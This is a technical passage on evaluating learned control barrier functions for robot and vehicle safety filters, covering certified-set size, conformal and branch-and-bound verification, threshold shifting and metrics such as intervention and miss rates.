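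A system of n state variables, each with dx/dt = x + u and |u| ≤ 1, illustrates the loss of set size. Each variable drifts away from zero, and the control can hold it only while |x| ≤ 1, so the largest certifiable set is a cube with half-width 1. A smaller cube with half-width r can be certified using h = r − max|x| and α(h) = h. The slack is 1 − r on this cube's boundary and changes by up to 2 per unit change in the largest |x|.

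Place the samples on a regular grid that includes the boundary. If neighbouring samples are a distance d apart on each axis, no state is more than d/2 from a sample in any coordinate, so every sample needs a slack of at least d. The boundary samples meet this only if r is at most 1 − d. With about a million samples, the largest provable cube is:

| State variables | Samples per axis | Half-width r | Share of the volume kept |
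|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 0.88 | 53% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.6% |

To limit the loss in ten dimensions to 5% on each axis, the grid would need 39 samples per axis, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ in total. Shrinking every axis by 5% would still remove about 40% of the volume, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. In two dimensions, the same cut removes less than 10%.

Much of this loss comes from the proof method. In the example, the condition holds more easily toward the centre, but the Lipschitz rule allows for the condition getting worse in every direction from every sample.

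### Guaranteeing most states instead of all

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, avoids the dense grid by making a weaker promise. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CP-NCBF*, apply it to barrier functions in four steps:

1. Train the network without any margin.
2. Draw N new random states and record the worst violation at each of them. A negative number means that every condition holds with room to spare.
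3. Sort the results, set aside a chosen number of the worst, and call the highest remaining value q̂.
4. If q̂ is positive, retrain with the conditions tightened by q̂, then test again.

The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that the violation is at most q̂ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all states. In the simplest case, the test discards no samples, and the number of samples N must satisfy (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For example, 6,905 samples with no violations give 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of states violate the conditions. The required number of samples does not depend on the dimension of the state space. The samples must be independent of the network, so each retrained version needs new ones.

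The guarantee covers only a share of the states and does not identify the exceptions. In a ten-dimensional cube with half-width 1, a layer only 0.0001 thick along the boundary contains 0.1% of the volume. So the condition could fail on the entire boundary of the certified set, where invariance depends on it, and the theorem would still hold. A filter also lets an aggressive nominal controller push the machine toward that boundary, so the machine may reach the exceptions far more often than random samples do.

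Tayal and colleagues tested the method on a car (three state variables), a drone in a fenced area (six), and a four-legged robot (eight). In simulation, the percentages of safe runs closely matched those promised. This is useful evidence, but the theorem applies to individual states, and each run passes through many of them.

For the car, the conformal method's certified set was visibly larger in the plotted slice than the set from a method that relies on Lipschitz bounds and dense sampling. Both sets avoided the obstacle. The Lipschitz method was practical only up to five dimensions, so the drone and the walking robot had no such baseline. For the drone, raising the guarantee from 99.5% to 99.9% of states shrank the certified set.

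The labels also affect the size of the set. The car test labelled everything outside a 3-by-3 square around the obstacle as safe and a square 0.4 units wide as unsafe. The space between the two squares, 55% of the area, has no labels. The conformal test rules out an empty set, because too many points labelled safe would then fail, but it accepts a boundary anywhere in the unlabelled space if the barrier condition holds.

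MS and colleagues apply the same idea to barrier functions learned from demonstrations. They calculate separate margins for the safe labels, the unsafe labels and the barrier condition, and divide the allowed error rate equally among the three. The guarantee covers states drawn from the three corresponding regions, which lie on or near the demonstrations. They compare these margins with a fixed margin in 100 simulated runs of a wheeled robot.

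| Training samples | Unsafe runs, fixed margin | Unsafe runs, conformal margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

With few samples, the conformal margins became large, which the paper says made the barrier highly conservative. These larger margins reduced the failure rate from 9.5% to 1.2%. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margin did better by only 0.3 percentage points. The comparison measures only safety, not how many safe states the larger margins excluded.

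### Proving the condition during training

A proof can cover every state without using one Lipschitz constant for the whole system. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) use branch and bound in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Their program divides the state space into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the slack in each. If the bound is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. Boxes that still fail supply new training data.

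The bounds are loose because the program bounds h, its gradient and the equations of motion separately, then combines the worst cases even if they never occur together. For example, x − x is always zero, but bounding the two terms separately for x between 0 and 1 gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval in half narrows the range on each half to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the slack is 0.1, boxes a tenth as wide as the original interval would be enough. The program can therefore reject a valid certificate, but smaller boxes reduce the slack that a proof needs. Splitting only the boxes that fail saves computation, although the worst-case number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

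Retraining on failed boxes can shrink or recover the set, depending on the training loss. It can repair a violation by changing h nearby or by pulling the boundary inward, and a loss that measures only validity does not favour either repair. Wang and colleagues train on the steady-state Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which also penalizes shrinking the set unnecessarily. They require a small extra margin in the barrier condition, which makes the set somewhat smaller, but they report a larger safe set than earlier neural barrier functions, which depended on an initial guess of the set.

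The verifier itself does not take the size of the certified set into account. For the vehicle, it would accept h = −e^(−kv), the earlier example with an empty certified set, if k is slightly larger than the slope of α.

Later methods combine training and proof differently. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* evaluates the loss on regions that enclose the whole boundary of the certified set, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. It compares its method with tools that alternate between training and verification by the share of successful training runs and the verification time, neither of which favours a larger set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, which leaves the proof until after training, trains h to stay away from zero by one margin at points labelled safe and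 by another at points labelled unsafe, partly for numerical stability.

### Shifting the boundary after training

When a trained network has small violations, engineers can raise the threshold above which a state counts as safe. Givens and colleagues give a rule for the value functions they study. If the learned value function V violates its equation by at most δ everywhere, it exceeds the true value by at most δ times the time horizon. Raising the threshold from zero to that amount removes every unsafe state from the certified set.

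They estimated δ with conformal prediction, using the 198,137th smallest violation among 200,000 random combinations of time and state. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the sampled region has smaller violations. The rule requires a bound that holds everywhere, so the shifted sets are estimates and are not formally proven.

For the six-dimensional two-aircraft problem, a three-dimensional grid solution determines the unsafe states, so learned solutions can be compared with the exact answer. The unsafe states occupy 7.36% of the state space. ConDR is the cautious method compared with DeepReach earlier. MADR adds training targets from a predictive controller to DeepReach, and ConDR-MADR combines these targets with ConDR's loss.

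| Method | Samples with a violation | δ | Threshold | Unsafe volume after the shift | Excess over the exact volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConDR | 3% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 28% |
| DeepReach | 52% | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.129 | 75% |
| ConDR-MADR | 11% | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.149 | 102% |
| MADR | 50% | 0.158 | 0.316 | 0.251 | 241% |

ConDR's shift removes about 2% of the safe states, while MADR's removes about 19%. The size of the shift depends more on how large the remaining violations are than on how often they occur. ConDR-MADR has violations at far fewer samples than DeepReach, but its violations are larger, so it needs a larger shift.

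The training loss accounts for much, but not all, of the difference. DeepReach and MADR need a threshold of 2δ over the one-second horizon because their networks can also exceed the current safety margin. The form of ConDR's network prevents this, so it needs a threshold of only δ.

Before the shift, the boundaries were about equally good. When Givens and colleagues used the exact solution to find the smallest threshold at which each method missed at most 1% of the unsafe states, the unsafe volume was 0.0763 for ConDR, 0.0760 for DeepReach and 0.0779 for MADR. Most of the volume that DeepReach and MADR lose therefore goes to covering errors that nobody can locate without the exact solution.

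A higher threshold also makes the filter intervene more often. In the three-dimensional version of the problem, DeepReach and MADR avoided all collisions only with a threshold of at least 0.03, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did with a threshold of zero. In the three-vehicle problem, the shifted unsafe region filled 25% of the state space for ConDR, 38% for DeepReach and 49% for MADR.

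## Measuring how permissive a certificate is

The last comparison used the share of the state space that each certificate rules out. An operator may care more about how often the filter intervenes, how large its corrections are, and whether the machine completes its task. Researchers use all of these measures to compare certificates, but a useless or invalid certificate can score well on any one of them.

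### The claimed set and the kept set

The claimed set is the certified set. The kept set contains the starting states from which the machine avoids failure in simulation while the filter runs. It depends on the nominal controller, the filter and the length of the simulation as well as on h.

Either the claimed set or the kept set can be the larger one. For the vehicle and the wall, the certificate that assumes brakes of 2 m/s² has a claimed set covering 92% of the box, but the real brakes can prevent a collision from only 83% of the box. The constant certificate h = −1 has an empty claimed set. Its gradient is zero, so no command affects the barrier condition. Many filters include a slack variable, which lets them violate the condition at a penalty when no command satisfies it. With h = −1, such a filter would pass every command through unchanged. If the nominal controller coasts, the vehicle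 then stays safe whenever it starts at rest or moving away from the wall, so the kept set is half the box.

The percentages that Tayal and colleagues reported for the car and the round obstacle measure kept sets. On the same measure, a policy that only imitated the recorded commands, without a certificate, scored 42.5%. Their own method scored 92.6%, but it kept the car safe in 98.3% of a separate set of 500 episodes. The 98.3% is above the maximum for uniformly drawn states, so those episodes must have started from easier states or ended sooner.

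For each method, So and colleagues plot two regions: the starting states from which the filter keeps the system safe, and the states where the nominal controller can still influence the command. A filter that takes over in every state might have a large first region, but its second would be empty.

Simulations also differ in what counts as a failure. Derajić and colleagues count a run as unsafe only if it reaches a failure state. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu and colleagues start every run inside the claimed set and count it as a failure if it leaves that set, even though a system that leaves usually stays out of the failure states. This test is stricter and closer to what a certificate is meant to guarantee. The runs by Derajić and colleagues are also lenient because they always use the control that raises h fastest, so they don't test whether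 a filter can keep the system safe when the nominal controller heads for the obstacle.

Simulated runs cannot replace a check of the barrier condition. Kim notes that where no allowed control satisfies the condition, the filter's command is undefined and the formal safety claim doesn't apply. Until someone checks the condition over the whole claimed set under the real control limits, the guarantee is only an assumption that a safe controller exists.

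### Share of the domain and share of the largest set

The share of the domain certified is the easiest measure to compute, since it requires only sampling random states and checking the sign of h at each. But it depends on the choice of domain. If the vehicle's domain extends to 10 metres from the wall instead of 2, the best certificate's share rises from 83% to 97%, because the added states are all easy to keep safe.

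Estimating a small certified share also takes many samples. Without the volume term, the certified share for the drone with a pendulum was 0.00572%. A test with 10,000 random states would find no certified state 56% of the time, so someone could wrongly conclude that the certified set is empty.

A better reference is the largest certifiable set, and the share recovered is the fraction of that set that the certificate covers. Computing this share requires the exact set, which grid methods provide only for small systems, or at least an outer bound on it, like the one from Korda and colleagues. The share does not account for wrongly certified states, so a function that certifies every state recovers 100%.

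Overlap accounts for both kinds of error. It is the volume two sets share divided by the volume they cover together, so identical sets score 1. Givens and colleagues compute it for the unsafe region of the two-aircraft problem, where their method ConDR scored 0.929 with three state variables. Their error rates imply an overlap of 0.993 for the safe regions with the same networks. Only 8.6% of the states are unsafe, so a function that labeled every state safe would score 0.914 on safe overlap and zero on unsafe overlap.

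Overlap also penalizes a missed collision and an unnecessary warning equally. In the six-variable version of the problem, DeepReach had a higher overlap than ConDR (0.950 against 0.924) but misclassified 1.23% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is an unsafe state that the certificate classifies as safe, and a false alarm is a safe state that it classifies as unsafe. Papers divide these counts by different totals. Givens and colleagues report misses as a share of all unsafe states, while Derajić and colleagues report them as a share of all states classified as safe. On the three-variable aircraft problem, MADR (the variant of DeepReach with extra training targets) missed 2.7% of the unsafe states. The same misses were about 0.25% of the states classified as safe, so the same networks look about ten times better by the second measure.

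False-alarm rates have the same problem. Derajić and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the number of states called unsafe. On a model of a robot moving relative to an obstacle, one training method had a false-alarm rate of 37% but still certified 87% of the domain, while another had a rate of 2.4% and certified 93%. The 37% applies only to the 13% of states that the first method excluded, so its false alarms cover about 5% of the domain.

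An empty set makes these rates still harder to interpret. Its miss rate is zero as a share of all unsafe states and undefined as a share of all states called safe. A high false-alarm rate does not always reveal the empty set either. In experiments by Derajić and colleagues on the body of a four-legged robot with nine state variables, the method that searches the full range of controls for its labels produced an empty set with all five random seeds, yet its measured false-alarm rate was 0.00%. Their own method, which certified 7% of the domain, had a rate of 3.14%.

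Those 7% were states from which simulated runs had stayed safe, so the empty certificate must have raised false alarms on at least that many. The measurement missed them, most likely because each run used controls computed from the gradient of the certificate under test. A collapsed function has no useful gradient, so the robot fails even where it could have stayed safe, which makes the warning look correct. Running the excluded states with an independent controller would avoid this.

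To combine size and reliability, Derajić and colleagues also report an effective safe volume, which is the certified share of the domain multiplied by the fraction of certified states whose runs stay safe. An empty set scores zero, but a set with many unsafe states can still score well. For an underwater vehicle with twelve state variables, training on the equation alone gave an effective volume of 0.33, close to the 0.36 of their own method. But runs failed from 22% of the states certified by training on the equation alone, compared with 1% of those certified by their method.

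Averages over random seeds can also hide failures. For the inverted pendulum, training on the equation alone gave an empty set with four of the five seeds. The miss rate is undefined for an empty set, so Derajić and colleagues have to leave those seeds out, and the 100% they report describes only the fifth.

### Volume ratios in many dimensions

If a set shrinks by a factor r along each of n axes, its volume shrinks by rⁿ. A volume ratio R therefore corresponds to a uniform scaling of R^(1/n) along each axis. The table converts some ratios from earlier experiments.

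| Comparison | State variables | Volume ratio | Scaling per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum set to Pareto set, drone near an obstacle | 12 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Hand-designed set to learned set, drone with pendulum | 10 | 53.87 | 1.49 |
| Predictive controller's set to learned set, same drone | 10 | 0.084 | 0.78 |
| Learned set with the strongest volume term to the set without it | 10 | 3.3 | 1.13 |
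| Learned set with the strongest volume term to the whole domain | 10 | 0.000191 | 0.42 |

Shrinking each axis of a twelve-dimensional set by 15% leaves only 14% of its volume, so a fraction that low need not mean the certificate nearly failed. In ten dimensions, a set with 54 times the volume of another is only about one and a half times as wide, and the learned set that filled 0.0191% of its domain has the same volume as a box that spans 42% of every axis.

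The conversion doesn't describe the shape of the set. In twelve dimensions, a set that covers the full range of eleven variables and 14% of the twelfth also has a volume ratio of 0.14. If the twelfth variable is forward speed, a drone that stays in the set may be too slow for its task. Reporting the certified range of each variable that matters for the task would show this.

Two-dimensional slices are easier to read, but they can reverse a ranking. In a slice from Liu and colleagues, the predictive controller's set looked larger than the learned set but was actually much smaller.

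A large volume is also not evidence that a set is valid. The hand-designed set in the table is by far the largest of the three sets for its drone, and also the least valid.

### The controls that a filter allows

As with the braking vehicle in the first section, α can change how much freedom a filter leaves without changing the certified set. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly, so dx/dt = u with |u| ≤ 1, and a wall stands at x = 0. With h = x, the certified set is x ≥ 0 for every choice of α. If α is linear with slope k, the filter requires

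u ≥ −kx.

At x = 0.5, a slope of 0.2 allows velocities from −0.1 to 1, which is 55% of the range, while a slope of 2 allows the full range. Both filters have the same certified set, so no measure of that set can distinguish them.

The share of controls allowed can, but it has to be averaged over states, and someone has to choose which states to include. It can also give a high score to a filter that is too permissive to work in practice. Real filters update their command at intervals. If the robot moves toward the wall at the highest allowed speed kx for an interval Δt, its distance from the wall goes from x to x(1 − kΔt), so it stays on the safe side only if kΔt is at most 1. With updates every 0.1 seconds and a slope of 20, a robot 5 centimetres from the wall is allowed to drive toward it at full speed, and would be 5 centimetres past it by the next update.

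Arslan and Atanasov (2026), in *Control Barrier Corridors*, measure this freedom through the goals that a robot may head for. Their robot moves toward a goal x* at velocity u = −κ(x − x*), where κ sets how fast it approaches. A goal is permitted if this command satisfies the barrier condition. For the robot and the wall, the permitted goals are those with

x* ≥ x(1 − k/κ).

When the robot is 1 metre from the wall, k = 0.2κ permits goals at most 20 centimetres closer, and k = κ permits every goal up to the wall. With k = 2κ, the permitted region extends 1 metre behind the wall. The filter would still stop the robot in time because it checks each new command, but some permitted goals are now unsafe. Arslan and Atanasov prove that for this kind of robot, all permitted goals are safe if h is convex and the two rates match.

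### Maximal permissiveness

The idea of a least restrictive controller is older than barrier functions. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for systems that move between discrete states, such as production lines. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. It is maximally permissive if it disables an event only when every correct supervisor would have to. When the supervisor can observe all events, the behaviours allowed by any two correct supervisors can be combined and enforced by a third correct supervisor, so a single most permissive solution exists.

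Reinforcement learning researchers use the same idea in shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues presented in 2018. A shield uses a finite model of the system to find the actions after which the system can still be kept safe. It either restricts the learner to those actions or replaces an unsafe action the learner chooses.

If two sets are controlled invariant, meaning that some control can keep the system inside each of them, then so is their union. A largest certifiable set therefore exists. In discrete time, the maximally permissive filter allows exactly those actions that keep the system in this set at the next step. In continuous time, any control is safe for at least an instant while the system is in the interior, so the filter allows every control until the system reaches the boundary. This is known as a least restrictive filter in work on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and Givens and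 colleagues use it in their tests.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) notes that a least restrictive filter's sudden switching often makes the motion jerky, and that small errors in the value function or its gradient can make the filter fail. In the robot-and-wall example, a least restrictive filter that updates every Δt seconds corresponds to a slope of 1/Δt, or 10 for updates every 0.1 seconds. A lower slope blocks some safe commands but makes braking smoother and gives some protection against delays.

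### Interventions, corrections and task success

The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the filter changes the nominal command. The size of the correction is the distance between the nominal and filtered commands, usually reported as a mean or mean square. Both measures require choosing a nominal controller and a set of starting states, and their values apply only to those choices.

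The two measures can also rank filters differently. Suppose the vehicle starts 4 metres from the wall and approaches it at 1 m/s under a nominal controller that coasts. Consider two least restrictive filters, one with a certificate that assumes braking of 1 m/s² and the other with a certificate that assumes 0.25 m/s².

| Assumed braking | Time coasting | Time braking | Intervention rate | Total squared correction |
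|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 3.5 s | 1 s | 22% | 1 |
| 0.25 m/s² | 2 s | 4 s | 67% | 0.25 |

The first filter is more permissive and intervenes a third as often as the second, but its squared correction is four times as large. Reporting only squared corrections would make the over-conservative certificate look better.

The intervention rate is also a poor measure of safety. In the three-variable aircraft problem with a pursuer that always turned toward the evader, MADR intervened in 5.3% of time steps and ConDR in 5.5%, but the evader collided in 9.0% of runs with MADR and in none with ConDR. From another set of starting states, which Givens and colleagues had not confirmed as safe, ConDR intervened in 8.8% of time steps. Rates from different sets of starting states are therefore not comparable.

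A filter never has to intervene if the nominal controller stands still. A low task success rate reveals this problem, as it does for the robot that avoided every collision but reached its goal in only a tenth of its runs. But task success depends heavily on the nominal controller, and a filter that never intervenes can have a high success rate along with many collisions. The success rate is therefore most informative when reported with the collision rate and the same two figures for the unfiltered controller.

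### Comparing methods at equal safety

A cautious method can miss fewer unsafe states just because it classifies more states as unsafe. To separate caution from accuracy, one can shift each method's threshold until all have the same miss rate, then compare how much of the state space each classifies as unsafe. A method whose lower miss rate came only from a uniform offset would lose its advantage in this comparison.

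Givens and colleagues made this comparison for both aircraft problems. The table shows the share of the state space that each method classified as unsafe (lower is better) at the smallest threshold that met the limit on misses.

| Method | 3 variables, misses ≤ 5% | 3 variables, misses ≤ 1% | 6 variables, misses ≤ 5% | 6 variables, misses ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.0854 | 0.0900 | 0.0716 | 0.0760 |
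| ConDR | 0.0827 | 0.0882 | 0.0716 | 0.0763 |
| MADR | 0.0835 | 0.0886 | 0.0720 | 0.0779 |
| ConDR-MADR | 0.0822 | 0.0884 | 0.0711 | 0.0754 |
| Exact solution | 0.0863 | 0.0863 | 0.0736 | 0.0736 |

With three variables, ConDR was more accurate than DeepReach. At a miss rate of 1%, its unsafe region was 2% larger than the exact one, compared with 4% for DeepReach. ConDR's lead over MADR was only 0.0004, about as large as the variation between seeds. With six variables, ConDR and DeepReach were level at a miss rate of 5%, and DeepReach was very slightly ahead at 1%. According to the paper's abstract, ConDR produces smaller unsafe sets than the baselines at equal miss rates, but the six-variable results do not support this for DeepReach.

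ConDR's extra safety still has value, because finding the matching thresholds required the exact solution, which nobody has for the systems that need a neural network. At its normal threshold of zero, ConDR missed 0.06% of unsafe states in the six-variable problem, so matching at a 1% miss rate meant using a less safe setting than it is designed for.

One can also compare how often methods intervene at matched collision rates. In the three-variable problem, the other methods had to intervene far more often than ConDR to avoid every collision. In the six-variable problem, ConDR had the fewest collisions at every threshold tested and intervened no more often than the others. At a threshold of zero, with the turning pursuer, the evader collided in 2.1% of runs with ConDR and 3.4% with DeepReach, and the filter intervened in 3.7% and 3.8% of time steps, respectively. A likely reason is that the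 filter steers by the slope of the value function, which a comparison of volumes ignores.

### Scores built on the value of h

Lin and colleagues prove that a certificate's average value and the margin by which it satisfies the barrier condition do not measure a property of the certified set, so a higher h should not be read as safer. For any positive values and any gradients at finitely many interior states, there is a valid barrier function that has them, certifies the same set, and equals the original near the boundary.

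The proof multiplies h by a positive function s that equals 1 outside small balls around the chosen states. Because s is positive, the product has the same sign as h, so the certified set stays the same. At each chosen state, the value of s sets the product's value, and the gradient of s sets the product's gradient.

The new gradients might violate the barrier condition with the old α. But the new function stays above a positive constant in the balls, so making α steeper for positive values allows whatever rate of decrease is needed there. The condition does not change at the boundary, where h = 0.

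Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and must keep its position x between −1 and 1. Both h = 1 − x² and h = (1 − x²)(1 + 10x²) are valid certificates for that interval. The first is highest at the centre, but the second rises from 1 at the centre to about 3 at x = 0.7, much closer to the edge. Lin and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning with a reward for high h can therefore push a robot toward less safe states.

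The theorem covers only what follows from validity. If a function must also equal the lowest future safety margin under a given policy, as in the method of So and colleagues, its value can be read as that margin, in metres for the vehicle. A trained network gives this margin only to the extent that it is accurate. The share of controls allowed also changes with the interior values of h, but that change reflects a real difference in how the filter behaves.

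Lin and colleagues instead propose the invariance authority demand, which depends only on the set, the equations of motion and the control limits. At each boundary state, the demand is the smallest factor by which one could scale the control limits and still stop the system from leaving the set. The demand of the whole set is the highest value on its boundary, and the set is controlled invariant exactly when that value is at most 1.

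For the vehicle's certificates, the demand equals the assumed braking b. A value of 2 means staying in the set would require brakes twice as strong as the real ones. A value of 0.01 means it requires only 1% of the available braking. That counts as very safe by this measure, but the certificate allows an approach speed of only 0.14 m/s at 1 metre from the wall. The demand measures how much control is held in reserve, so it has to be read together with a measure of the set's size.

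### A short reporting protocol

Five items would expose the main ways in which a certificate can look better than it is:

1. The certified share of a stated domain, the number of samples behind it, and the value of h at a few states that the task requires.
2. The share of the certified boundary where an allowed control can hold the system, and the share of certified states from which runs fail. At least one nominal controller in these runs should head for the failure set.
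3. Task success, collisions and distance travelled, with and without the filter, from the same starting states.
4. The intervention rate and size of the corrections, together with α and the time between updates.
5. For comparisons, results at equal miss or collision rates, and separate results for every random seed, including those that produced an empty set.

The first three items are enough to distinguish a good certificate for the vehicle from three bad ones. The task is to start at rest 2 metres from the wall, drive 1 metre toward it and stop.

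| Case | Certified share of the box | Certified states that lead to failure | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate, b = 1 | 83% | 0% | Completed |
| Empty certificate, h = −1 | 0% | Undefined | Same as without a filter |
| Policy that brakes and then stays at rest | 83% | 0% | Never completed |
| Oversized certificate, b = 2 | 92% | At least 9% | Completed |

No single column separates the first row from all the others.
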